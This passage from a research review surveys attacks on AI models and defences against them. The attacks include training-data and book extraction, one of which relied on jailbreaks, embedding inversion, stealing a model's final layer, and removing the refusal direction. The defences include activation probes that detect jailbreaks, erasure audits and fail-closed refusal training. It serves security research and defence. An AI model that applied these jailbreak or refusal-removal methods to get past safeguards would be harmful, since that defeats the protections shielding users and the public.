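where σ² is the variance of the activations along a direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. If cT = 1, fine-tuning undoes 95% of the change along a direction with variance 3, but only 10% along one with variance 0.1. Xiao and colleagues therefore aimed the unlearning at low-variance directions. In their best combination of methods, the score after fine-tuning was 31.6%. Much of the credit belongs to an existing technique that also avoids high-variance directions and reached 37.2% without their addition. Added to the standard method alone, their change barely helped (53.9%).

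### Individual training examples

A model can also memorise individual training items. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each. By a strict numerical measure, they recovered near-copies of 94 training images, about one for every 3,700 captions. The total rose to 109 when they included copies that people recognised by eye. Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, and 58% were photographs of a recognisable person.

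The same approach recovered 23 images from Imagen, a private Google model, using 1,000 captions. That rate is much higher than Stable Diffusion's, partly because the researchers tried only the 1,000 most duplicated captions. In a test on unusual images, which gives a better comparison, Imagen reproduced three of 500, each of which appeared only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Nasr and colleagues think Imagen memorised more because it was larger and trained for longer on less data.

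They used only prompts and outputs, but they had to know the captions. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, did not need captions. They tracked where Stable Diffusion's image latents settled over thousands of repeated noising and denoising runs, and recovered logos, product photographs and furnished rooms that online shops use to display artwork. Reverse image searches found close matches on the web, and earlier researchers had traced two of the rooms to duplicated training images. Sharma and Martiniani give examples instead of a total, so the number of images they recovered is hard to compare with the 94 images. Their method uses latent space directly without requiring anyone to interpret it, but it does require control over the denoising process, which a hosted service might not offer.

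Language models can reproduce much longer passages. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and asked for the rest. They could see only the models' text output. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered almost word for word in one run with each model.

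| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank them by overall risk. This book was also unusually easy to recover. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less.

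White-box access does not guarantee a better result. Schwinn and colleagues used a learned embedding to help Llama 3 8B continue passages from the first Harry Potter book. The overlap with the real text rose from 0.11 to 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, for sentences they had not used in the optimisation. The models are too different for a direct comparison, but what a model has memorised may matter more than how much of its internals an attacker can see.

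Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies in September 2025. When the 90-day disclosure period ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer in Anthropic's chat interface by then, but the researchers don't attribute this to their findings. For downloadable image generators, *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that protections applied during generation don't stop an attacker who has the full weights.

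### The text behind a stored embedding

Search engines and chatbots that look up documents often represent a whole passage as a single vector, called a text embedding. A separate model, the encoder, produces these vectors, and companies store millions of them in databases. Some companies keep only the vectors because they believe nobody can reconstruct the text from them.

Researchers have known since 2023 that someone who can query an encoder can often recover text from its embedding. That year, Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly in their most successful test. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted the method to newer commercial encoders, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. From OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization.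 The health examples were prompts containing keywords such as "symptom", not medical records, and their repetitive wording may have made them easier to recover. These lower rates do not show that newer encoders are safer, because the two studies used different texts and settings.

An attacker who steals a database of vectors may not know which encoder produced them. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to translate vectors from an unknown encoder into the space of a known one. They had no access to the unknown encoder and no examples of the same text in both spaces. The network learned from the overall arrangement of a million vectors from each space.

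They then applied an existing inversion tool to the translated vectors of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. For the best pair of encoders, the results revealed some information about 80% of the emails, as judged by an AI model. The reconstructions were often vague. For example, the tool turned an email with the subject "Enron Bashing on Frontline" into a garbled phrase about an employee's complaint to the public. Such output could be enough for a thief to identify which emails deserve attention, but not to read them.

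The success of translation also depended on the data. When Jha and colleagues translated between two of the encoders, GTE and GTR, they checked how often the translated vector was closer to the correct one than to any of 8,191 others. The rate was 92% after training on a million GTE vectors, 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000. On medical records, the rate ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the pair of encoders. For translations into the space of CLIP, the best rate was 35%.

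*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares other ways of reconstructing text and reports that all of them need either access to the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. The translation method needs neither, but recovers less.

Of the four targets, this one comes closest to requiring an interpretable latent space. To guess the topic of a tweet or the disease in a medical record, Jha and colleagues compared the translated vector with the known encoder's vectors for possible labels. They didn't need to know what individual directions meant, because an encoder is designed to put related texts close together.

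*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes adding noise to the vectors as a common defence and dismisses another, multiplying every vector by a secret number. Multiplying (3, 4) by 2 gives (6, 8), but both vectors become (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1, so an attacker doesn't need the secret number. Noise is harder to undo, although *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) presents an attack that first trains a network to remove it.

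### Part of the model itself

A language model's last step, which produces the token scores, is a matrix multiplication:

scores = W g

Here g is the final activation, a list of h numbers, and W is a matrix of weights. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so some scores can be calculated from others. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words and an activation of two numbers, x and y, and its scores are x, y and x + y. The third score equals the sum of the first two for every prompt. Someone who saw enough scores could work out that they were all computed from only two numbers.

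Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this pattern to recover W from two of OpenAI's smaller models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12. The activations have 1,024 numbers in ada and 2,048 in babbage, which OpenAI had never confirmed. The team also found the exact size for GPT-3.5-turbo, but withheld it at OpenAI's request. They estimated that recovering that model's whole final layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version, but did not attempt it.

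The attack needed more than text output. OpenAI's API also let users see the probabilities of the most likely tokens and raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

The recovered layer doesn't give an attacker a readable latent space. For any invertible matrix G,

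W g = (W G)(G⁻¹ g)

Both versions produce the same scores, so the outputs can't show which one the model uses. The attacker gets the weights in an unknown mixture of coordinates and learns nothing about the earlier layers, where researchers have found directions for refusal. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer and no immediate practical consequence of knowing that layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) argues that the same kind of output can reveal somewhat more about the architecture, such as whether the model passes information through a narrow component before the final layer.

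### What shared geometry would mean for surrogates

The translation results also raise the possibility that different models arrange concepts in the same way, in which case findings from a surrogate should carry over to a closed model. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a version of it for one family of training methods, showing that two models' representations match up to a rotation if the models learn from data that reflect the same underlying world in the same way. Because a rotation preserves every distance, such a match would be ideal for an attacker with a surrogate.

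Measurements on existing models are less clear. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examined that evidence, correcting for the fact that large models can receive high similarity scores partly by chance. As summarised in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), it found that larger models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues reply that the correction itself may have removed the evidence of wider agreement, and they consider the question open.

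A surrogate model can have the same nearest neighbours as its target but different distances between items. For example, if the surrogate places "cat", "dog" and "airplane" along a line at 0, 1 and 10, and the target places them at 0, 1 and 3, each item has the same nearest neighbour in both. But a step of 5 from "dog" towards "airplane" goes just over halfway in the surrogate and far past "airplane" in the target. An attacker could therefore learn from the surrogate which direction to move in, but not how far.

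Some of the similarity may also have little to do with concepts. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more similar to each other than trained ones were, with scores of 0.864 and 0.612, so part of the similarity comes from the architecture. Among trained models, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model computes an answer.

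Even perfect agreement would not be enough. Jha and colleagues needed tens of thousands of vectors from the unknown encoder to learn a good translation, and a chatbot that returns only text provides none. They also worked with encoders, and translating the activations of a chat model might be harder. An attacker without vectors from the target can only test prompts from the surrogate on it, as Collu and colleagues did.

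### What designers choose to expose

Exposing a model's vectors is a separate decision from making the model interpretable. A company can publish a detailed study of a model's features while its service returns only text. OpenAI had disclosed little about the models that Carlini and colleagues attacked, but two settings in the interface still allowed them to extract a layer. Those settings had legitimate uses, and Carlini and colleagues suggested forbidding users to combine them as an alternative to removing either.

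Stored embeddings need the same care as the documents they represent, and Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls for them. A company that deletes a customer's messages but keeps the vectors may still hold much of what the customer wrote. Hiding vectors does little to protect memorised books and photographs, because the model can reproduce them in ordinary outputs. Developers have to address this by changing the training data, for example by removing duplicates, or by filtering the output.

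Interpretability matters more once a service exposes activations. A thief with a million activations has to work out what they mean, unless a published probe for something like illness lets the thief start searching them for it immediately. A developer who publishes probes for a model therefore has an extra reason to keep its users' activations private.

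## What defenders gain from interpretable latent spaces

A company that hosts a model can read the activations behind every request, while its users normally see only the outputs. Developers can use this access to audit a safeguard, detect misuse or repair a weakness. But they can read activations without understanding them, so interpretation helps only when knowing what a feature represents, or where in the model a concept appears, makes a defence work better. Developers must also weigh such a defence against methods that need no interpretation, such as adversarial training or a filter on the output.

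### Auditing an erased concept

Developers usually test concept erasure by counting how often the edited model draws the concept on request. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter test, SAE-Audit, which compares the edited model with the original.

The researchers give both models pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene. An SAE trained on the original model describes the activations of both, so the researchers can compare them feature by feature. Suppose a feature responds more strongly to the cat than to the dog, by 4 in the original model but by only 1 in the edited one. Erasure has removed three quarters of the difference, which makes the feature a good candidate for restoring. The researchers combine a few dozen such features into a vector v, weighting each by its difference in the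 original model. They then add v to the activations while the edited model draws new scenes:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the change. The prompt and the weights stay the same. As a control, the researchers give the same values to randomly chosen features.

They applied this test to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six erasure methods and 13 concepts. The table shows, for some of the concepts, how often a detector recognised them after the change. ESD-x is a version of ESD that changes only the denoiser's cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes only the rest of the denoiser. MACE, a separate method, also edits cross-attention.

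| Erased concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74% | 10% | 76% | 62% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Truck | 96% | 79% | 62% | 34% |
| Fire hydrant | 69% | 18% | 92% | 56% |
| Monet's style | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Seurat's style | 94% | 55% | 78% | 91% |
| Pikachu | 9% | 3% | 0% | 6% |
| Spider-Man | 24% | 4% | 55% | 3% |

Random features never brought back cats erased with UCE, and they brought back the erased concept in at most 8% of tests anywhere in this table. Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if it returned at least 20 percentage points more often than with random features and the difference was significant. By this standard, they recovered the concept in 26 of 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but in only 14 of 39 involving styles, characters or logos.

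The results are exploratory. Shi and colleagues ran each audit twice, using two criteria for choosing where to intervene, and the table gives the better result. They also adjusted parts of the method after seeing test results. When they fixed the method in advance and generated new pictures with a model from which UCE had erased cats, the detector found a cat in only 7 of 48 (15%), compared with none for random features. A pilot on a FLUX model with a dog breed erased found the breed in 11 of 48 pictures, compared with 8 of 48 for random features.

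The detector sometimes rewarded fragments, such as cat fur without a cat. But when three people judged a sample of the UCE pictures, 10 of 20 showed a recognisable cat in the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for random features. The effect therefore seems real for cats, though its size is uncertain.

The audit also leaves unclear how much of the concept the edited model retains, because the vector comes from the original model and carries information about the concept. Adding the vector can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The audit shows that the edited model can still draw a cat when it receives the right internal signal, but not that the model could produce that signal itself.

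### Whether the audit needs interpretable features

Shi and colleagues also tried simpler changes to the activations. Every method in the next table had the same access to the models, so comparing them helps to separate the value of interpretation from the value of access. SAeUron is an existing erasure method that selects SAE features differently, and the researchers reversed it to restore concepts. All the figures use the same one of the two criteria.

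| What the researchers added | Objects | Styles | Characters and logos | Nudity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features weakened by erasure | 68% | 24% | 17% | 66% | 40% |
| SAE features selected as in SAeUron | 62% | 22% | 20% | 21% | 35% |
| Difference-in-means direction | 20% | 37% | 4% | 18% | 20% |
| Linear probe direction | 7% | 8% | 1% | 6% | 5% |
| Random features | 4% | 1% | 1% | 5% | 2% |

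SAE features restored objects more than three times as often as a difference-in-means direction did, so breaking the activations into features seems to have helped. The comparison may somewhat exaggerate the benefit, because the researchers tuned the size of the change for their own method and then used the same size for the plain directions. It also doesn't show that the features weakened by erasure are the best ones to choose. In a separate test on cats erased with UCE, features selected by SAeUron's method restored 21 of 48 cats, while the researchers' selection restored 8.

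Styles gave the opposite result. A plain difference-in-means direction restored Monet's brushwork, which the SAE features had not done under any of the six erasure methods. A developer who relied on the SAE alone might have concluded that Monet's style was gone. This is another case of partial coverage, because an audit that restores nothing rules out only the features, places and strengths that the auditors tried.

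Some failures are easy to find without interpretable features. In about a fifth of the candidate tests, the edited model still drew the concept when asked for it directly, so Shi and colleagues had nothing to restore. Recovering latents doesn't require interpretable features either, but it starts from a picture of the object. SAE-Audit uses no picture, so its results can't come from information in one. A developer has good reason to use both methods, since each supplies different outside information.

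The audit should help developers more than attackers because it requires the original model, from before the concept was erased. A company that erased a concept from a private model still has the original. An outsider who had the original could prompt it for the concept directly, without using the audit.

### Detecting misuse from activations

A language model computes activations for every token of a prompt before it writes the first word of its answer. A probe can turn those activations into a score almost immediately. If the score is above a threshold, the service can refuse the request or send it to a slower, more accurate classifier. The probe can also score the answer as the model writes it, so the service can stop the answer partway through.

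False alarms matter a lot because most requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 90 harmful requests and 99,990 harmless ones. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it would flag only about 500 harmless requests.

*LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025), also known as ConceptGuard, relies on interpretation more directly than most detectors. Aswal and Hudelot trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the small language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They discarded features that rarely activated or that responded to stock phrases, leaving 134 that seemed to represent meaningful content. They then wrote logical rules for when to block a prompt, such as when enough of these features activate on the same word.

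Their best rule caught 78.8% of disguised harmful requests but also blocked 21.6% of harmless ones. Llama Guard, a text-only safety classifier from Meta, caught 39.2% and raised no false alarms. These figures don't show which detector is better, because Llama Guard might have caught more at a more sensitive setting while raising some false alarms. The rules are also less transparent than they look, because each of the 134 features responded strongly to several categories of harm. A developer who sees which feature triggered a block still may not know why.

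Interpretation can also guide a detector's design without supplying its features. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) copied activations from harmful requests into matching harmless ones to see which caused a refusal. The effect was usually strongest just after the harmful word, in layers partway through the model, and had weakened by the end of the prompt. This suggested that detectors that read only the end of a prompt, or average over all of it, could miss the signal.

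It also suggested why some attacks might be easy to detect. In these models, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A string added to the end of a request can change the model's answer, but it can't change the activations at earlier tokens. An attacker who rewrites the whole request avoids this limit.

Hu and colleagues built a detector called SALO that scans activations across several layers and tokens and keeps the strongest signals. They left known jailbreaks out of its training data and tested it on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set the threshold to allow 10% false alarms on XSTest, a collection that includes harmless questions that sound harmful. SALO caught 85–100% of harmful requests, in plain form and with three types of attack, while a linear probe caught 32–99%.

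Methods that don't read activations were less consistent. A perplexity filter, which blocks text that looks unlike ordinary language, caught every attack with a string of gibberish but at most 67% of those written in readable language. SmoothLLM, which compares the model's answers to several randomly altered copies of a prompt, ranged from 2% to 95%. But SALO depends on the model recognising that a request is harmful, so it may miss a request in a code that the model can't read.

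When the researchers replaced SALO's strongest signals with an average on the Llama model, detection of the readable attacks fell from 100% to zero. The experiments with copied activations had indicated that averaging would dilute the signal, so interpretation led to a useful design choice. Engineers could have made the same choice by comparing a few versions of the detector.

### Probes in commercial services

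Google DeepMind found the same weakness in averaging when it developed probes for its Gemini language models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since deployed probes based on this work.

Suppose a prompt of 10,000 tokens contains a harmful request of 10 tokens. If the harmful tokens each score 5 and the rest each score −1, the average is −0.994, and the prompt looks harmless. Using the highest score instead solves this, but then one misleading token in a long, harmless document can cause a false alarm. One probe that used only the highest scores wrongly flagged 82% of long, harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore favoured a design that averages over short stretches of text and uses the highest average. The table compares this design with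 a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash following written instructions to classify each prompt.

| Test | Averaging linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless questions about cybersecurity | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
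| Missed: attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks spread over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe did about as well overall as the language model, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. It was better at finding attacks in long prompts but worse at recognising attacks spread over a conversation or rewritten as stories. When the probe handled clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error rate was lower than for either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

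Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs automatically, to search for better probes. Starting from an existing design, it produced a probe that performed about as well as the one the researchers had designed. The search used error rates and didn't require an explanation of how Gemini represents cyberattacks. This is good evidence that most of the benefit came from access to activations combined with trial and error.

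Anthropic uses a probe in a similar way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every conversation as the model writes its answer, and the system smooths the scores so that one unusual word doesn't end the conversation. The system passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model trained as a classifier, then combined the probe's and classifier's scores.

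A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters uses about 8 billion per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

Paid testers looked for jailbreaks in this system and three earlier ones that used only text classifiers. The table counts serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

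| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Refusals in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier combined with the probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

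The probe's clearest benefit is its lower cost, about an eighth that of the best text-only system. The evidence that it protects better is weaker. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, but they would have found only one or two at the third system's rate, so the difference could easily be luck. The systems also protected different models, and the one with the probe refused slightly more requests in normal use than the third system.

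A separate experiment gives better evidence that activations contain useful extra information. On about 7,000 recorded attempts to get forbidden information, combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. The probe tended to make different mistakes from the text classifiers, whose mistakes were more alike. Cunningham and colleagues used the same test data to choose how much weight to give each detector, which may have made the combinations look better than they are. The experiment did not require knowing which concepts the probe had learned to detect.

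Attackers can also target such detectors, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### Stopping an image before it is finished

Developers can intervene at several points inside an image generator. *InGuard* (2026), from Alibaba's AAIG group, presents a system with three such safeguards. A classifier reads the prompt embedding and blocks clearly unsafe requests. For less serious cases, another component edits the embedding to remove unwanted concepts, so the user may still get a picture. A third safeguard checks the unfinished image.

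That last check works because many newer generators predict the whole remaining path from noise to picture at each step. If t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished picture, the generator's current estimate of the finished latent is

x̂ = xₜ + (1 − t)v

where xₜ is the unfinished latent and v is the predicted change from noise to picture. Suppose one number starts at 2 and should end at 7. At t = 0.4 it has reached 4, and a perfect prediction of v would be 5. The estimate is therefore 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, the correct final value, although the latent is still mostly noise. Real predictions are less accurate, but they often show what the picture will contain well before the end.

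In tests on five image generators with InGuard, 97.9–98.8% of risky requests ended without an unsafe picture. This rate matched or exceeded that of an ordinary combination of a prompt filter and a filter on the finished image. InGuard also interfered with harmless requests 57.5–73.5% less, and skipped at least half of the denoising steps for pictures that it stopped partway through. The researchers built the test prompts with the same process as the training prompts, so InGuard might do less well on other kinds of requests.

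Only the component that edits the embedding uses interpretable directions. It finds them by encoding the names of 34 unwanted concepts, including cartoon characters such as SpongeBob, and removes the matching part of a prompt's embedding. The other two components are ordinary classifiers that read internal vectors. The system saves computation by checking early, which requires access to the unfinished latent but no understanding of its directions.

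### Repairing an image generator

To stop recovered latents from bringing erased objects back, Weng and colleagues propose a repair called IRECE, which works while the generator is running. It uses the scores in the cross-attention layers to find the area of the picture most closely associated with the erased concept. It then replaces that part of the latent with fresh noise:

z* = (1 − M) ⊙ z + M ⊙ ξ

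M is 1 inside the area and 0 elsewhere, ξ is random noise, and ⊙ multiplies the values at each position. If the latent contains an airplane in a blue sky, IRECE keeps most of the sky and puts noise where the airplane was. The edited model then fills the gap, ideally without drawing another airplane.

In the hardest test, with latents recovered from the edited model and an empty prompt, IRECE reduced the reappearance rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. For Receler, which already includes adversarial training, the rate fell from 94.4% to 42.2%, so IRECE reduced a weakness that adversarial training on prompts had barely reduced. In the published examples, airplanes and ships mostly disappeared, while other content took the place of cats and dogs.

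IRECE uses interpretable structure, since it has to locate the part of the latent that corresponds to the concept. It doesn't need a sparse autoencoder, because the cross-attention scores already link each position to a word. The main comparison is between images made with and without IRECE, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from locating the right area and how much from adding noise.

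A filter on the finished picture might keep the object from users as well as IRECE does. Weng and colleagues counted reappearances with an object detector, and a service could use the same kind of detector to block those pictures. With IRECE, however, the user still receives a picture. Neither measure would stop someone who runs the model on their own computer. The attack in the hardest test requires access to the edited model's weights, so IRECE would help against it only if the attacker had those weights but still had to generate pictures through the company's service.

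*Concept Steerers* (2025) describes a method that changes the prompt embedding. It uses an SAE to find features for unsafe concepts and adjusts them at generation time, without retraining the generator. The paper reports that the method runs about five times faster than the best previous one.

### Giving refusal more than one route

The discovery that removing a single direction can switch off refusal in language models suggested a different repair. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) compare today's models to a lock that opens when it breaks. They found that six types of jailbreak all weakened the refusal direction, by up to 83%. Other directions can also affect refusal, but they didn't preserve it once this one was removed.

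Their method, published in February 2026, trains a model to refuse by several routes. They first find a direction that controls refusal. They then remove it from the activations and train the model to refuse harmful requests without it. Next they look for a new refusal direction, remove both, and train again. After k rounds, the activation that the model has to work with is

h̃ = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions that together cover all the refusal directions found so far. If an activation is (3, 4, 5) and the first two numbers have already served for refusal, only (0, 0, 5) remains, so the model has to learn to refuse using the third. The removal takes place only in training. Afterwards, the model can use all the routes at once. Training on harmless requests discourages it from refusing everything.

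Coalson and Hong tested the method on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Against models without extra protection, the six attacks succeeded about 28% of the time on average. The table compares their method with four other forms of safety training. DeepRefusal also uses interpretation, but it removes a single refusal direction during training. The other three don't use one.

| Training method | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
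|---|---|---|
| Practice at refusing after a harmful beginning | 11.1% | 77.8% |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 4.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 76.9% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 77.6% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 88.5% |

Latent adversarial training is the most important comparison because it uses activations without interpreting them. A program changes the activations in whatever way makes harmful answers more likely, and further training teaches the model to resist those changes. Latent adversarial training did better than DeepRefusal, so knowing one refusal direction gave no advantage over this approach. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against fail-closed alignment, but the difference of 0.44 percentage points wasn't statistically significant. Latent adversarial training did better on two of the five models, including Gemma 2 9B, where one type of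 attack still succeeded against fail-closed alignment 21.5% of the time.

The larger difference is in how many harmless requests the models answered. Most of it comes from XSTest, where models with fail-closed alignment answered 80% of the harmless questions and those with latent adversarial training answered 61%. On everyday requests, the figures were 97% and 94%. Coalson and Hong had included 200 other XSTest questions in their training data, which may explain part of the advantage. Their method also worked considerably worse when they trained on answers from a different model instead of the model's own.

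Interpretation made a clearer difference to how refusal works inside the model. On Llama 3 8B, Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions they had found in training, and harmful requests still succeeded only 1% of the time. They also trained a version in which each round removed only the newest direction. Removing all ten directions from that version raised the success rate from 0% to 97%. Removing the earlier directions as well during training therefore gave the model a backup way to refuse that it otherwise lacked. The researchers understand less of this backup than the count of ten suggests, because the last five directions were barely active on any of the prompts they examined. The model may also refuse in other ways that a single direction can't describe.

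This backup could make abliteration harder, but people who have the weights can still remove refusal by fine-tuning.

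## Publishing findings and granting access

A better method of training refusal protects only the models trained with it. The question in the fourth premise, whether defenders cancel an attacker's gain, therefore depends partly on who can act on a finding. A company can change its hosted model for every user at once, but it can't change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

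### Who gains from a published finding

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list the factors that determine whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. Publication gives attackers little if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another. The same is true if they never read the research, can't understand it or lack something else the attack requires. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

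Publishing a finding helps defenders less if they already know it or can't use it. The benefit to them also depends on how many people will start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how much it costs to get it to everyone who needs it.

Publishing a flaw in ordinary software often favours defenders, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Flaws in door locks can be harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system, building by building, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

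Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. This reason doesn't apply well to the refusal direction, which is a weakness in the AI system itself. Any fix would reach everyone who uses a hosted model, but it wouldn't automatically reach copies that people have already downloaded.

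| Factor | Attack on a hosted model | Attack on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find the direction themselves? | Only in a surrogate | Yes, by averaging activations over a few hundred prompts |
| Is the direction enough for an attack? | No, they still need a prompt that works | Yes, they can edit the weights |
| Does every attacker have to understand it? | No, people can share a prompt that works | No, people can share an edited model |
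| Is there a fix? | Partly: more routes to refusal, probes and filters | No, since the owner can undo it |
| Who can spread the fix? | The company | Each owner, if willing |

Sharing probably matters most for downloaded models. Only a small group of people had the skill to find the refusal direction but needed a paper to show them how. But once one of them uploads an edited model, using it takes no more skill than using any other downloaded model, so the paper ends up helping even people who have never heard of latent space.

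Defenders may also already know a finding before it is published. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that large technology companies are often the defenders most likely to discover something independently. Anthropic and Google employ their own interpretability researchers, so they probably learn less from publication than a small developer or a university group does.

### How many attacks a fix has to reach

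A simple model shows how much depends on spreading the fix. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose 30% of attacks succeed before anyone publishes a finding. After publication, attackers who use it succeed 40% of the time against models without a fix, and 10% of the time against models whose developers have used the finding to make one. If the fix covers a share s of use, and attacks are spread in the same way as use, the average success rate is

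0.10s + 0.40(1 − s) = 0.40 − 0.30s

The average falls below the original 30% only if the fix covers more than one third of use. It falls to 13% if the fix covers 90% of use, but rises to 37% if the fix covers only 10%.

More generally, let B be the success rate before publication, A the rate for informed attackers against unfixed models, and F their rate against fixed ones. Publication lowers the average if

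s > (A − B) / (A − F)

The fix needs less coverage when attackers gain less from the finding. If the finding raised their success rate only from 30% to 32%, the threshold would drop from 33% to about 9%. The third premise therefore affects the fourth, because even a fix that few developers adopt can make up for a small gain.

The value of s can approach 1 for a hosted model, but it is close to 0 for attackers who run their own copy, because they have no reason to install a fix. A business that runs an open-weight model for its customers falls in between. It has a reason to install a safer version, and its customers can't remove that version. So s depends on who controls the copy under attack, which can't be determined from the model's licence alone.

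The formula doesn't account for attackers choosing their targets, so fixed models may receive a much smaller share of attacks than of ordinary use. If a fix covers 80% of use but only 20% of attacks, the average success rate is 34%, higher than before publication. The formula also treats every attack as equally harmful and leaves out any new attackers whom the publicity attracts. The starting rate of 30% is too low for downloaded models, whose owners can already remove refusal by fine-tuning. For these models, publishing another method may change little.

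Fixes also take time. If a company repairs its whole service t months after publication, the average over the first year is

0.40(t/12) + 0.10(1 − t/12)

Publication then lowers the average for the year if the repair takes less than eight months, but attackers have the advantage until it arrives.

The most important option left out is telling developers privately. If they can make the same fix while attackers learn nothing, the average is 0.10s + 0.30(1 − s). With half of use fixed (s = 0.5), that is 20%, compared with 25% after publication. In this model, private disclosure is better than publication whenever the fix is incomplete. But this assumes that the finding stays secret and that the finder contacts every developer who would have read the paper. Publication can also lead outsiders to design a better fix or show that the finding was wrong.

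### Misuse and faster AI progress

The benefits of outside scrutiny are central to the case for openness. Barez and colleagues oppose restricting interpretability research as a whole, but they support coordinated disclosure, in which researchers who find a weakness in a deployed model work with its developer on a fix before releasing a detailed analysis. They also suggest that developers test their systems before deployment against adversaries who have full knowledge of the safeguards. Publishing details of a safeguard that passes such a test is less risky because the safeguard doesn't depend on secrecy.

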